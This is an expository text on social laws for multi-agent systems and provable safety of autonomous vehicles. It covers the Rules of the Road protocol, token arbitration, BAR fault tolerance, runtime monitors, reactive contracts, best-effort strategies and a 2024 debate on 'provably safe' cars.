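*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies shared rules for robots. One of its examples is a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could plan for every encounter, and robots that had to negotiate every encounter might do little else. A social law is a set of restrictions that all the programmers accept in advance, such as "keep to the right of the path". Each programmer gives up some options and can then rely on the other robots to follow the same restrictions.

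The test case is a grid of n × n squares on which all robots move at the same time, one square per step. The first law, for robots that cannot sense one another, requires every robot to move constantly along a single loop through every square. All the robots advance together, so the distances between them along the loop never change and no two meet. Each robot also passes every square within n² steps, so it reaches any goal. The law guarantees safety and progress, but it is very inefficient. On a 10 × 10 grid, a robot whose goal is the square just behind it has to travel 99 squares.

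A second law gives the robots more freedom but requires each to detect robots on neighbouring squares. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a network of one-way streets over the grid, and robots follow a prescribed route through the blocks between the streets. The first robot to reach a junction goes first. A rule of giving way to the right would not be enough, because four robots that met at a junction could each wait for the next one forever. If the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, a trip that takes t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n steps under this law, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long.

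Shoham and Tennenholtz also give a general definition of a useful law. They pick out a set F of states that an agent may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two states s₁ and s₂ in F, the agent has a legal plan that takes it from s₁ to s₂ whatever the other law-abiding agents do. In the notation used so far, the law restricts both σ and Ω. To be useful, it must forbid enough to stop the others from blocking the agent, while still leaving the agent a legal way to reach its goal.

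Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known program can find one quickly in every large case. In the proof, some actions work only if the law forbids an opposite action, so each prohibition helps agents in some states and takes away an option in others. Finding a combination of prohibitions that works in every state amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle.

The difficulty of finding a law matters less than it might seem, because designers only have to find it once, before the robots start, and some useful laws, such as keeping right, are obvious without simulating route planning. The problem also becomes solvable in polynomial time if an agent's state splits into a few components and only a small, fixed number of laws affects each one. For example, a robot's position may depend on traffic laws but not on a law about closing windows.

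### The "Rules of the Road" protocol

In *Rules of the Road*, Cai and colleagues designed a protocol for cars by hand. They adapted a solution to the drinking philosophers problem, a puzzle in computer science about neighbours who share bottles and must settle among themselves who drinks next. The cars drive on a grid of squares with lanes, junctions and traffic lights. In each time step, every car makes one move, which it chooses as follows:

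1. **Turn order.** Among cars travelling the same way on the same road, the car in front chooses first. Cars that are level choose at the same moment, and cars on different roads have no order between them. Each car works out the order only for its neighbours, but these local orders never contradict one another because they all follow from positions along the road.
2. **Intended action.** Each car picks the action that does best on a ranked list of ten rules, with safety and traffic law above progress. At this stage it ignores the rule against hitting moving cars, because otherwise no car would ever propose a lane change. It applies that rule later.
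3. **Conflict requests.** Two intended actions conflict if the cars would collide or if the car behind would no longer have a safe backup plan. A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any conflicting car that is level with it or behind it. It may not do so if the lane change would be unsafe even with the other car braking as hard as possible.
4. **Tokens.** Each car counts the time steps since it last moved towards its destination. A car wins if it has more tokens than every car that it sent a request to or received one from. ID numbers break ties.
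5. **Final action.** A car involved in a conflict may change lanes only if it has won and the move is safe for the cars around it. A car that received a request and lost has to brake. Other cars that may not do what they intended keep to their lane.

The backup plan is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops. Suppose car C needs to move into the right-hand lane to turn at the next junction, and car D is just behind it in that lane. C has been stuck for four steps and has four tokens, while D has just moved and has none. C sends a request and wins because it has more tokens, so D brakes and C moves over.

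### Why the cars never collide

The safety proof uses Owicki and Lamport's recipe. Its invariant is that every car has a safe backup plan, which Cai and colleagues assume is true at the start. They then show that no move by a car can cause a collision or take away any car's backup plan. The argument depends on where the other car is:

- **Ahead.** The car ahead has already chosen, so the car behind can take that choice into account. Braking is always a safe option.
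- **Behind.** The car behind has kept enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. A car changing lanes cannot cut in too closely, because the protocol forbids lane changes that would leave the other car unable to stop.
- **Level.** The two cars choose at the same moment, so the turn order doesn't help. But at most one car in a group of conflicting requests can win, and the others brake or keep to their lane.
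- **On another road.** Traffic lights keep crossing traffic apart. A car that wants to turn left across oncoming traffic waits until the light turns red and the oncoming lanes are clear.

None of these arguments depends on the number of cars, so the theorem holds at any traffic density. Each car has to consider only the cars in a limited region around it, which also avoids the growth in joint actions.

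### Why every car arrives if there are few enough

The tokens prevent a car from losing forever. A waiting car gains one token per step, while any car that beats it moves forward and drops back to zero tokens. New rivals also start from zero, so the waiting car eventually has the most tokens and keeps that lead until it moves.

Winning is not enough for a car if the space in front of it never clears. Cai and colleagues handle this case by induction along the road. On a stretch where cars leave the network, the car closest to its destination arrives first and makes room for the one behind it, and so on down the line. The stretch before it can then empty into this one. If the road network has no loops, the argument covers every car.

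Cars can block one another in a loop. If there is a car on every square of the road around a city block, and each is waiting for the car in front to move, no car can ever move, however many tokens it has. If one square is empty, the car behind it can advance, which leaves a gap for the next car. The gap travels backwards round the loop until every car has moved.

The progress theorem therefore assumes sparse traffic, which means

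N < M − 1,

where N is the number of cars on the whole network and M is the number of squares in its smallest loop, not counting junctions. This leaves at least two empty squares in every loop.

The condition is very restrictive. If the smallest loop has 40 squares, the theorem applies to at most 38 cars, regardless of the city's size. In a busier city, someone would have to hold cars back at the edge, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those cars ever get in. Cai and colleagues call the condition conservative and leave the prevention of loop deadlocks to future work.

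### What the proofs assume and what the simulations test

For safety, Cai and colleagues assume that

- every car follows the protocol and moves according to the same model, so there is only one class of car;
- requests, token counts and signals of intention arrive without error;
- every junction has traffic lights, every car knows their state, and cars that obey them cannot collide there;
- all cars start on different squares, each with a safe backup plan.

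For progress, they also assume that

- traffic is sparse;
- roads have at most two lanes in each direction;
- red lights last long enough for waiting cars to change lanes, but not forever;
- no fixed obstacle stands on the road, and each car approaches its destination as if it were an obstacle, so that it can stop there.

An example in Cai's thesis shows why it matters that cars have the same information. Two cars that rank their rules identically approach a yellow light. One expects it to turn red and slows down, while the other expects it to stay yellow and drives on. They collide.

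Cai and colleagues simulated the protocol on a straight road, a map of small city blocks and a map of large ones. They ran each map 100 times for 250 time steps, with new cars appearing at random at the edges. No cars collided in any run. By the end, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on the straight road, 36% on the small blocks and 43% on the large blocks.

The simulated cars never collided, as the theorem predicts. The runs are a useful check on the program and the proof, because a collision would have revealed a mistake in one of them. But all the cars followed the protocol, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists, so the runs do not test whether the protocol would be safe on a real road.

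The arrival figures provide little evidence about the progress theorem, because the simulations deliberately included more cars than its sparse-traffic condition allows. Cai and colleagues report that no deadlock occurred anyway, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. The low percentages do not contradict the theorem, since it sets no deadline for arrival and some cars entered shortly before the simulations ended.

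These figures come from the preprint. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, Cai and colleagues claim the same two guarantees, safety in all traffic and progress in sparse traffic, and again report that simulations support them. They call the protocol a "behavioral contract" there and add that it lets people assign blame.

### Tokens at the bridge

The Rules of the Road protocol sends requests only between cars heading in the same direction, so it doesn't cover two cars that meet head-on. The token rule still works at the one-lane bridge if A and B can exchange their token counts and ID numbers before each round. The car with more tokens goes and the other waits. If the counts are equal, the car with the lower ID goes. Suppose A has ID 1 and B has ID 2.

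| Round | A's tokens | B's tokens | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The counts are equal and A has the lower ID, so A crosses and B waits |
| 2 | A has left | 1 | B crosses |

Both cars compare the same numbers, so exactly one of them wins and they cannot collide. One car crosses in each round, so both are across within two rounds. Together, these facts prove all three properties.

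The IDs are necessary because two identical cars that run the same deterministic program on the same information always make the same choice, so they either both go or both wait.

IDs would be enough for only two cars, but the tokens matter when more arrive. Suppose cars with lower IDs than B's keep arriving at A's end. If IDs alone decided, B would wait forever. With tokens, B has one after the first round and the next car to arrive has none, so B goes in round two.

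A single message error can cause a crash. Suppose car A has three tokens and car B has five, but the last count A received for B was two. A goes because three is more than two, and B goes because five is more than three. The cars could avoid this by waiting whenever they lack the other's current count, but then a broken radio could keep both waiting forever.

### Why would a driver obey?

Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory of social laws assumes that agents obey, but an agent built by a different designer may find some laws irrational to follow. On the bridge, a rational driver has a reason to obey the result of the token comparison but no reason to report its tokens honestly.

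If B expects A to follow the protocol, B does best to wait when A has won and go when B has won, and the same is true for A. Obeying the result is therefore an equilibrium. The protocol also solves the equilibrium selection problem by determining which of the two orderly outcomes the cars play.

But B can gain by overstating its tokens. If it claims to have 1,000 in the first round, it crosses immediately and A has to wait. The lie doesn't cause a collision, because both cars still compare the same numbers, but it does undermine the proof of progress. If cars that claim 1,000 tokens keep arriving at B's end, an honest A may wait for a very long time, and if the newcomers raise their claims as A's count rises, A never crosses. If every car claims the highest number the system accepts, the IDs always decide who crosses first, and a car with a high ID may wait forever.

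A designer might respond by punishing liars, and Cai's definition of blame could help. Under that definition, an action is blameworthy if it breaks the agent's own guarantee, causing another agent's assumption to fail and something bad to happen. But someone must be able to prove that the agent broke its guarantee, and a false token count may leave no evidence.

### When only some participants comply

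Computer scientists faced a similar problem with services that have no central owner. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, designed a system in which people store backup copies of one another's files. A participant may want to save its own files without storing anyone else's, and some computers may be broken or under an attacker's control. They divide the participants into three types:

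- **Byzantine** participants may do anything, whether or not it benefits them.
- **Altruistic** participants follow the protocol even when breaking it would pay.
- **Rational** participants break the protocol if and only if they gain by it.

The BAR model is named after its three kinds of participant, Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Here Ω limits how many agents may behave arbitrarily, whereas in most of the proofs described so far it limits what each agent may do. Aiyer and colleagues assume that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine and that all the others are rational, so the guarantees do not depend on anyone being altruistic. They aim to prove safety and progress for every participant that is not Byzantine.

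One approach is to design a protocol that rational participants have no reason to break. The designer proves first that following the protocol exactly is in every rational participant's interest, and then that safety and progress hold if everyone except the Byzantine participants follows it. *BAR Games* (Clement, Napper and colleagues) describes a general method for simplifying the design and analysis of such protocols. A less demanding approach is to let rational participants deviate when they benefit from it, and to prove that safety and progress still hold when they do.

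Aiyer and colleagues use several techniques to make cheating unprofitable:

- **Proofs of misbehaviour.** Participants sign their messages. If one of them signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together amount to a confession.
- **Refusing service.** Silence is harder to punish, because an outsider can't tell whether a participant failed to send a message or its accuser is lying. Participants therefore stop serving anyone who fails to send them an expected message.
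- **Balancing costs.** Where the protocol allows a choice between two messages, the designers make sure that the less helpful one is not cheaper to send.
- **Penance.** A participant that replies late has to do extra work.

The first technique could catch some lies about tokens. An honest count rises by at most one per time step, so if a car signed a count of 3 at step 10 and 40 at step 11, the two messages would prove that it had lied. A car that exaggerated from its first message onwards would escape this check.

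These techniques assume that a trusted authority controls who may join and gives each participant a single identity, which prevents an attacker from posing as hundreds of participants. They also assume that rational participants do not collude, benefit from the service in the long run, and follow the protocol if it is a Nash equilibrium. Rational participants are also assumed to be cautious, expecting the largest possible number of Byzantine participants to act in the way that hurts them most. Aiyer and colleagues consider the membership assumptions reasonable for their intended groups, such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory. With the bound of (n − 2)/3, the system could tolerate up to 9 Byzantine co-workers or 166 Byzantine students.

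At the core of the system, many computers run the same program and agree on the order of requests. This core stays safe however long messages take, but it makes progress only while they arrive reasonably promptly. The complete backup service needs prompt messages for safety too, because it guarantees a file only until an agreed date. The prototype could back up 100 MB to ten computers in under four minutes and recover the data even if three of them failed.

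This kind of guarantee does not transfer easily to cars. For n = 2, the bound (n − 2)/3 is zero, so the theorem allows for no Byzantine car at the bridge, and allowing for one takes at least five participants. A backup system can survive a destroyed copy because other computers hold the data, but even with more cars, a vote among the honest ones cannot stop a car that is already driving onto the bridge. Nearby cars might use such a system to agree on who has waited longest, which would protect progress against false token counts. They would still need worst-case distances to protect themselves from a car that ignores the result.

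A similar limit applies if one human driver who sends no messages joins the cars in Rules of the Road. A protocol car can still follow the human safely if it always allows for the human's hardest braking, as in RSS. It is less protected beside the human, who may change lanes without a request, or at a junction, where the human may run a red light. If the human parks in the only lane, the cars behind keep collecting tokens but cannot pass.

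## How is an assumption about other agents checked, and what is left when it fails?

If a human parks in the only lane, this breaks an assumption of Rules of the Road but doesn't refute its theorem. A proof shows what follows from an assumption, so it would still be correct if no real driver had ever met that assumption. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* acknowledges that its own proofs can show that a model has no bugs but not that the model is realistic.

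Engineers therefore have to check assumptions by other means. They can compare the assumptions with recorded traffic before a car goes on sale, and the car can monitor for violations as it drives. Neither check catches everything, so engineers also have to decide what the module should still guarantee after an assumption fails.

### Do models of drivers fit recorded traffic?

In *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, Sarkar (2022) tested thirty models of drivers' decisions on recordings of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy city intersection. For every car turning left or right, Sarkar set up a new game each second, covering the next five seconds. This produced more than 12,000 games. The players were the turning car, the cars in lanes that crossed its path, and the cars just ahead of those. Each player chose a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or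 starting the turn, and then an exact path and speed. The payoffs combined progress, distance from other cars and giving way to pedestrians.

The models belonged to four families, which assumed that drivers

- look only at their own payoffs, and either hope for the best outcome or guard against the worst;
- are a mixture of such people and others who respond optimally to them;
- play a Nash equilibrium;
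- choose the best reply to the belief that everyone else will follow the traffic rules.

All four allowed for mistakes with a rationality parameter λ, as in quantal response. The fourth family's predictions had payoffs closest to those of the drivers' actual choices, and it also did best on a standard statistical measure of fit. If anything, the scoring favoured models with several solutions, such as Nash equilibrium, because Sarkar compared each driver's choice with the model's closest solution.

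Sarkar also measured how often a model predicted the right manoeuvre. The best-fitting kind of model averaged 75%, slightly less than the 78% for a simple model in which drivers just follow the rules. Sarkar explains that many of the recorded situations, such as approaching the intersection, involve no strategic reasoning. Even the simple model was wrong more than a fifth of the time. Many such errors are harmless, for example when a driver waits although the model predicted a turn, but a safety proof has to rule out all the harmful ones.

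The fit also depended heavily on the situation. In one version of the best-fitting model, λ averaged about 25 for cars at low speed and 9 for cars at high speed. Payoffs run from roughly −1 to 1. Under the quantal response formula, drivers at low speed would choose an action with a payoff 0.2 below the best one about 0.6% as often as the best one, compared with about 16% as often at high speed. So this model predicts drivers least well at high speed, where a wrong prediction can do the most damage.

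These results are useful for building traffic simulators, but they come from one intersection. They also suggest that drivers rely on one another to obey the rules. If so, other drivers may have left no room for a car that breaks a rule.

### Checking a limit on behaviour

A limit on speed or braking is easier to check than a theory of how other agents reason, because engineers can measure speed and braking directly. But recordings can only show that violations are rare. Suppose none of 3,649 recorded vehicles braked harder than the assumed limit. If those vehicles were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 vehicle in 1,200 does so. A car in city traffic may meet that many vehicles within days. The result also applies only to similar roads and weather.

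Mitsch and colleagues' theorems hold for any value of the obstacles' top speed V, so they suggest that an engineer choose V from the measured distribution of speeds, for example two standard deviations above the average. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of obstacles will be faster than V. The theorem doesn't change, but the guarantee for the real robot becomes probabilistic.

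Recordings made before a new car goes on sale cannot show how people will behave around it. Drivers who learn that it always brakes for them may cut in front of it more often.

### Monitors built from the proof

Mitsch and colleagues also describe how to check assumptions while the robot is moving. A method called ModelPlex turns the verified model into a monitor, which tests whether the change between two successive sets of sensor readings is possible under the model. If it isn't, the robot starts a fail-safe action, such as stopping.

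The robot cannot simply run the model to find out, because the model leaves many choices open and uses differential equations to describe motion. Instead, the theorem prover KeYmaera X derives a formula in ordinary arithmetic before the robot is deployed, together with a proof that the formula correctly represents the model. The robot then only has to insert its measurements. For passive safety, the formula requires that

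- the obstacle's measured speed is at most V;
- the robot's own speed is not negative, and its controller has reset its clock;
- the controller has chosen to brake fully, to stay where it is, or to accelerate within its limits along a suitable curve when the obstacle is far enough away.

The last condition checks the robot's own software. If the planner requests an unsafe acceleration, the monitor can reject the request before the robot carries it out. The first condition checks the environment assumption, and the monitor can only react after the obstacle has moved faster than assumed.

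The alarm may come too late to prevent a collision. The robot from the earlier examples moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and allows for obstacles moving at up to 1.5 m/s. It has just started to accelerate with a person 3.03 m away, the smallest gap its distance test accepts, when the person begins running towards it at 4 m/s. The monitor raises the alarm 0.1 seconds later and the robot brakes at once. They collide about 0.43 seconds after the alarm, while the robot is still moving at about 1.2 m/s. If the person had started running more than 6 m away, the robot would have stopped before they met.

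An alarm is useful only if there is enough time between the violation and the harm. Consider three assumptions that car A might make about car B at the bridge:

- **"B goes within three rounds if A keeps waiting."** If B is still there after round three, A knows that the assumption has failed and can cancel any plan to go in round four.
- **"B waits whenever A goes."** The first evidence against this assumption is a collision.
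- **"B eventually goes if A keeps waiting."** No alarm can ever go off, because B might always go in the next round.

The monitor also depends on the sensors. If the camera misses a cyclist, the monitor has no speed to compare with V. Confidence-aware prediction, which widens a robot's forecasts when a person's behavior stops matching the robot's model, has the same two weaknesses.

### Contracts that change when an assumption fails

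Even if the alarm comes in time, a plain contract of the form α → γ requires nothing more of the module once α is false.

*Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) illustrates the problem with a car park run by robot valets. The contract assumes that each valet works at a certain speed and guarantees customers a maximum waiting time. One car gets a flat tyre, so its valet is slower than assumed. The assumption is now false, so all the other valets could stop working without breaking the contract. The designer could weaken the assumption to allow for one very slow valet, but would then have to promise a much longer waiting time even when nothing goes wrong.

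Combining several contracts, as in (α₁ → γ₁) ∧ (α₂ → γ₂), helps only if one of the assumptions holds for the whole run. If α₁ holds in the morning and α₂ in the afternoon, both may be false for the day as a whole, and the contracts again guarantee nothing.

Phan-Minh's solution is a reactive contract, which has four parts:

1. a set of possible assumptions;
2. a set of possible guarantees;
3. a list of the orders in which one assumption may replace another;
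4. for each of these orders, the guarantee that the module must provide under each assumption.

The module must provide the current guarantee while the current assumption holds, and switch guarantees as soon as another assumption replaces it. No two assumptions may allow the same first state, because the module might then be unable to determine which one applies.

At the bridge, for example, the first assumption could be that A has received B's current token count, and its guarantee would be that both cars cross within two rounds. The second assumption could be that the count is missing, and its guarantee would be that A never collides. If B's radio fails, A is no longer guaranteed to make progress, but it must still wait until B has left. If the radio failed under a plain contract that assumed it worked, A could drive onto the bridge before B had left.

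Phan-Minh also shows how a computer can work out which guarantees remain possible after a failure. In the example, one robot carries crates between three islands joined by two bridges, while a second robot patrols the islands and supervises deliveries. One bridge works only while a robot holds down a button, and the buttons and the other bridge can break. Phan-Minh combined the robots' possible starting islands with the possible breakdowns to get 72 assumptions, and listed seven goals, such as delivering crates to the far island again and again. A laptop took about 40 minutes to check all 504 pairs of assumptions and goals. A further step reduced the 72 assumptions to nine groups.

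Planning for a failure can change what the robots do before it happens. If a particular button breaks while both robots are on the home island, neither can leave. When the designer asks for a strategy that can survive this breakdown, the computer finds one that achieves all seven goals and never puts both robots on that island at once, as long as they don't both start there.

A reactive contract guarantees nothing if the assumptions change in an order the designer left out, and Phan-Minh acknowledges that potential failures are hard to anticipate.

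### Best-effort strategies

Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin proposed best-effort strategies in 2021, which don't require a list of failures. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy reaches the goal against all the same opponents and at least one more. This applies the idea of dominance from the section on perfect rationality to the module's own strategy. A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no strategy can guarantee the goal. For goals in linear temporal logic, finding one is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis.

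Suppose A's goal is to cross the bridge without a collision, and its contract assumes that B goes within three rounds if A keeps waiting. All three modules below fulfil the contract, but they do different things when the assumption fails:

| Module | B goes by round three | B goes in round four | B would go later | B never goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until B has left, then goes | A crosses | A crosses | A crosses | A waits forever |
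| Goes in round four at the latest | A crosses | Collision | A crosses | A crosses |
| Never goes if B is still there after round three | A crosses | A waits forever | A waits forever | A waits forever |

If we consider every possible B, the module in the last row is not best-effort, because the one in the first row succeeds in all the same cases and more. But the module that goes in round four is best-effort, because it succeeds when B never goes first, a case in which the patient module fails. The definition counts a collision and an endless wait equally as failures, so it doesn't require a module to favor the safer outcome.

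Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, with Alessio Lomuscio and Aniello Murano, also studied best-effort strategies for a series of assumptions, each weaker than the last. The designer first finds the best-effort strategies under the strongest assumption, then keeps only those that are also best-effort under the next one, and so on. If the second assumption at the bridge is that B eventually goes, only the patient module remains. Requiring safety against every B first, as before, also rules out the collision.

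### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

In 2024, researchers argued about whether guarantees that depend on assumptions justify calling a car safe. David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that such guarantees are useful and that engineers could build them in layers. The car would run on verified basic software, its sensors would have known failure rates, and simple, provable code would block any action that violated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Together, these layers would provably limit the car's risk of *causing* an accident. Manheim compared this to a proof that assumes Newtonian physics without verifying it.

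Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A car has to recognise when it meets something new, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will. The car must also predict the movements of toddlers, deer and people on vehicles invented after it was built. Dietterich said that safety also takes continued work after a system goes into use, including investigating near misses, and that budget cuts and staff turnover can undermine that work.

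Manheim accepted the general claim but denied that it affected the narrower goal of building a car that doesn't cause accidents. Manheim compared this to software security, where it is worth proving that a program has no known technical flaws even though someone may still trick a user into revealing a password.

This reply only partly answers Dietterich. If a car fails to recognise a new kind of scooter and hits it, the car may well be to blame. Manheim's argument excludes this case by assuming that the sensors work correctly or fail at a known rate, but engineers can't measure how often a car will misjudge things that don't exist yet.

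Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" ("modulo" means roughly "apart from") and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added the words in square brackets to the post's title.

A commenter named Oliver objected more strongly, arguing that RSS assumes pedestrians follow its rules, which real pedestrians don't, and that a slippery road or a misread road layout could also cause a crash. The post originally stated that cars obeying the rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. Oliver pointed out that this means such cars would never have accidents if their sensors worked, which RSS does not prove. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts and natural events such as lightning.

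Oliver was right about the original sentence but wrong that the rules don't mention pedestrians. Another commenter found a passage about children near a school in an archived copy of the RSS website. Manheim also quoted the RSS paper, which requires a car on a residential street to be able to stay at least 50 cm from a pedestrian. Oliver still thought a car could follow RSS and drive recklessly near people if its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim replied that no driver can both get anywhere and avoid every pedestrian who jumps out from behind an obstacle.

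The two sides were defending different properties:

- □ ¬(our car collides)
- □ (our car collides → somebody else has broken a rule)

Oliver wanted "provably safe" to mean the first property, and Dietterich's examples also concern harm regardless of who is to blame. Manheim defended the second, arguing that an AI system would have to control everything around it to ensure that no harm occurs. Mitsch and colleagues take a similar position, calling a robot safe if it is never to blame for a collision. The second property becomes the first if we assume that nobody else ever breaks a rule, an assumption Oliver rejected.

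The second property also requires a clear account of who caused what. One commenter asked who is at fault if a car skids on oil. Blame seems easy to assign if somebody poured the oil on purpose, but less so if a lorry overturned, or if the road was icy and the city could have salted it earlier. Even when somebody removed a stop sign, a more careful car might have detected the danger at the junction. RSS assigns blame by defining in advance which movements of cars and pedestrians are reasonable, but the commenter doubted that such definitions could ever cover enough unusual situations on real roads.
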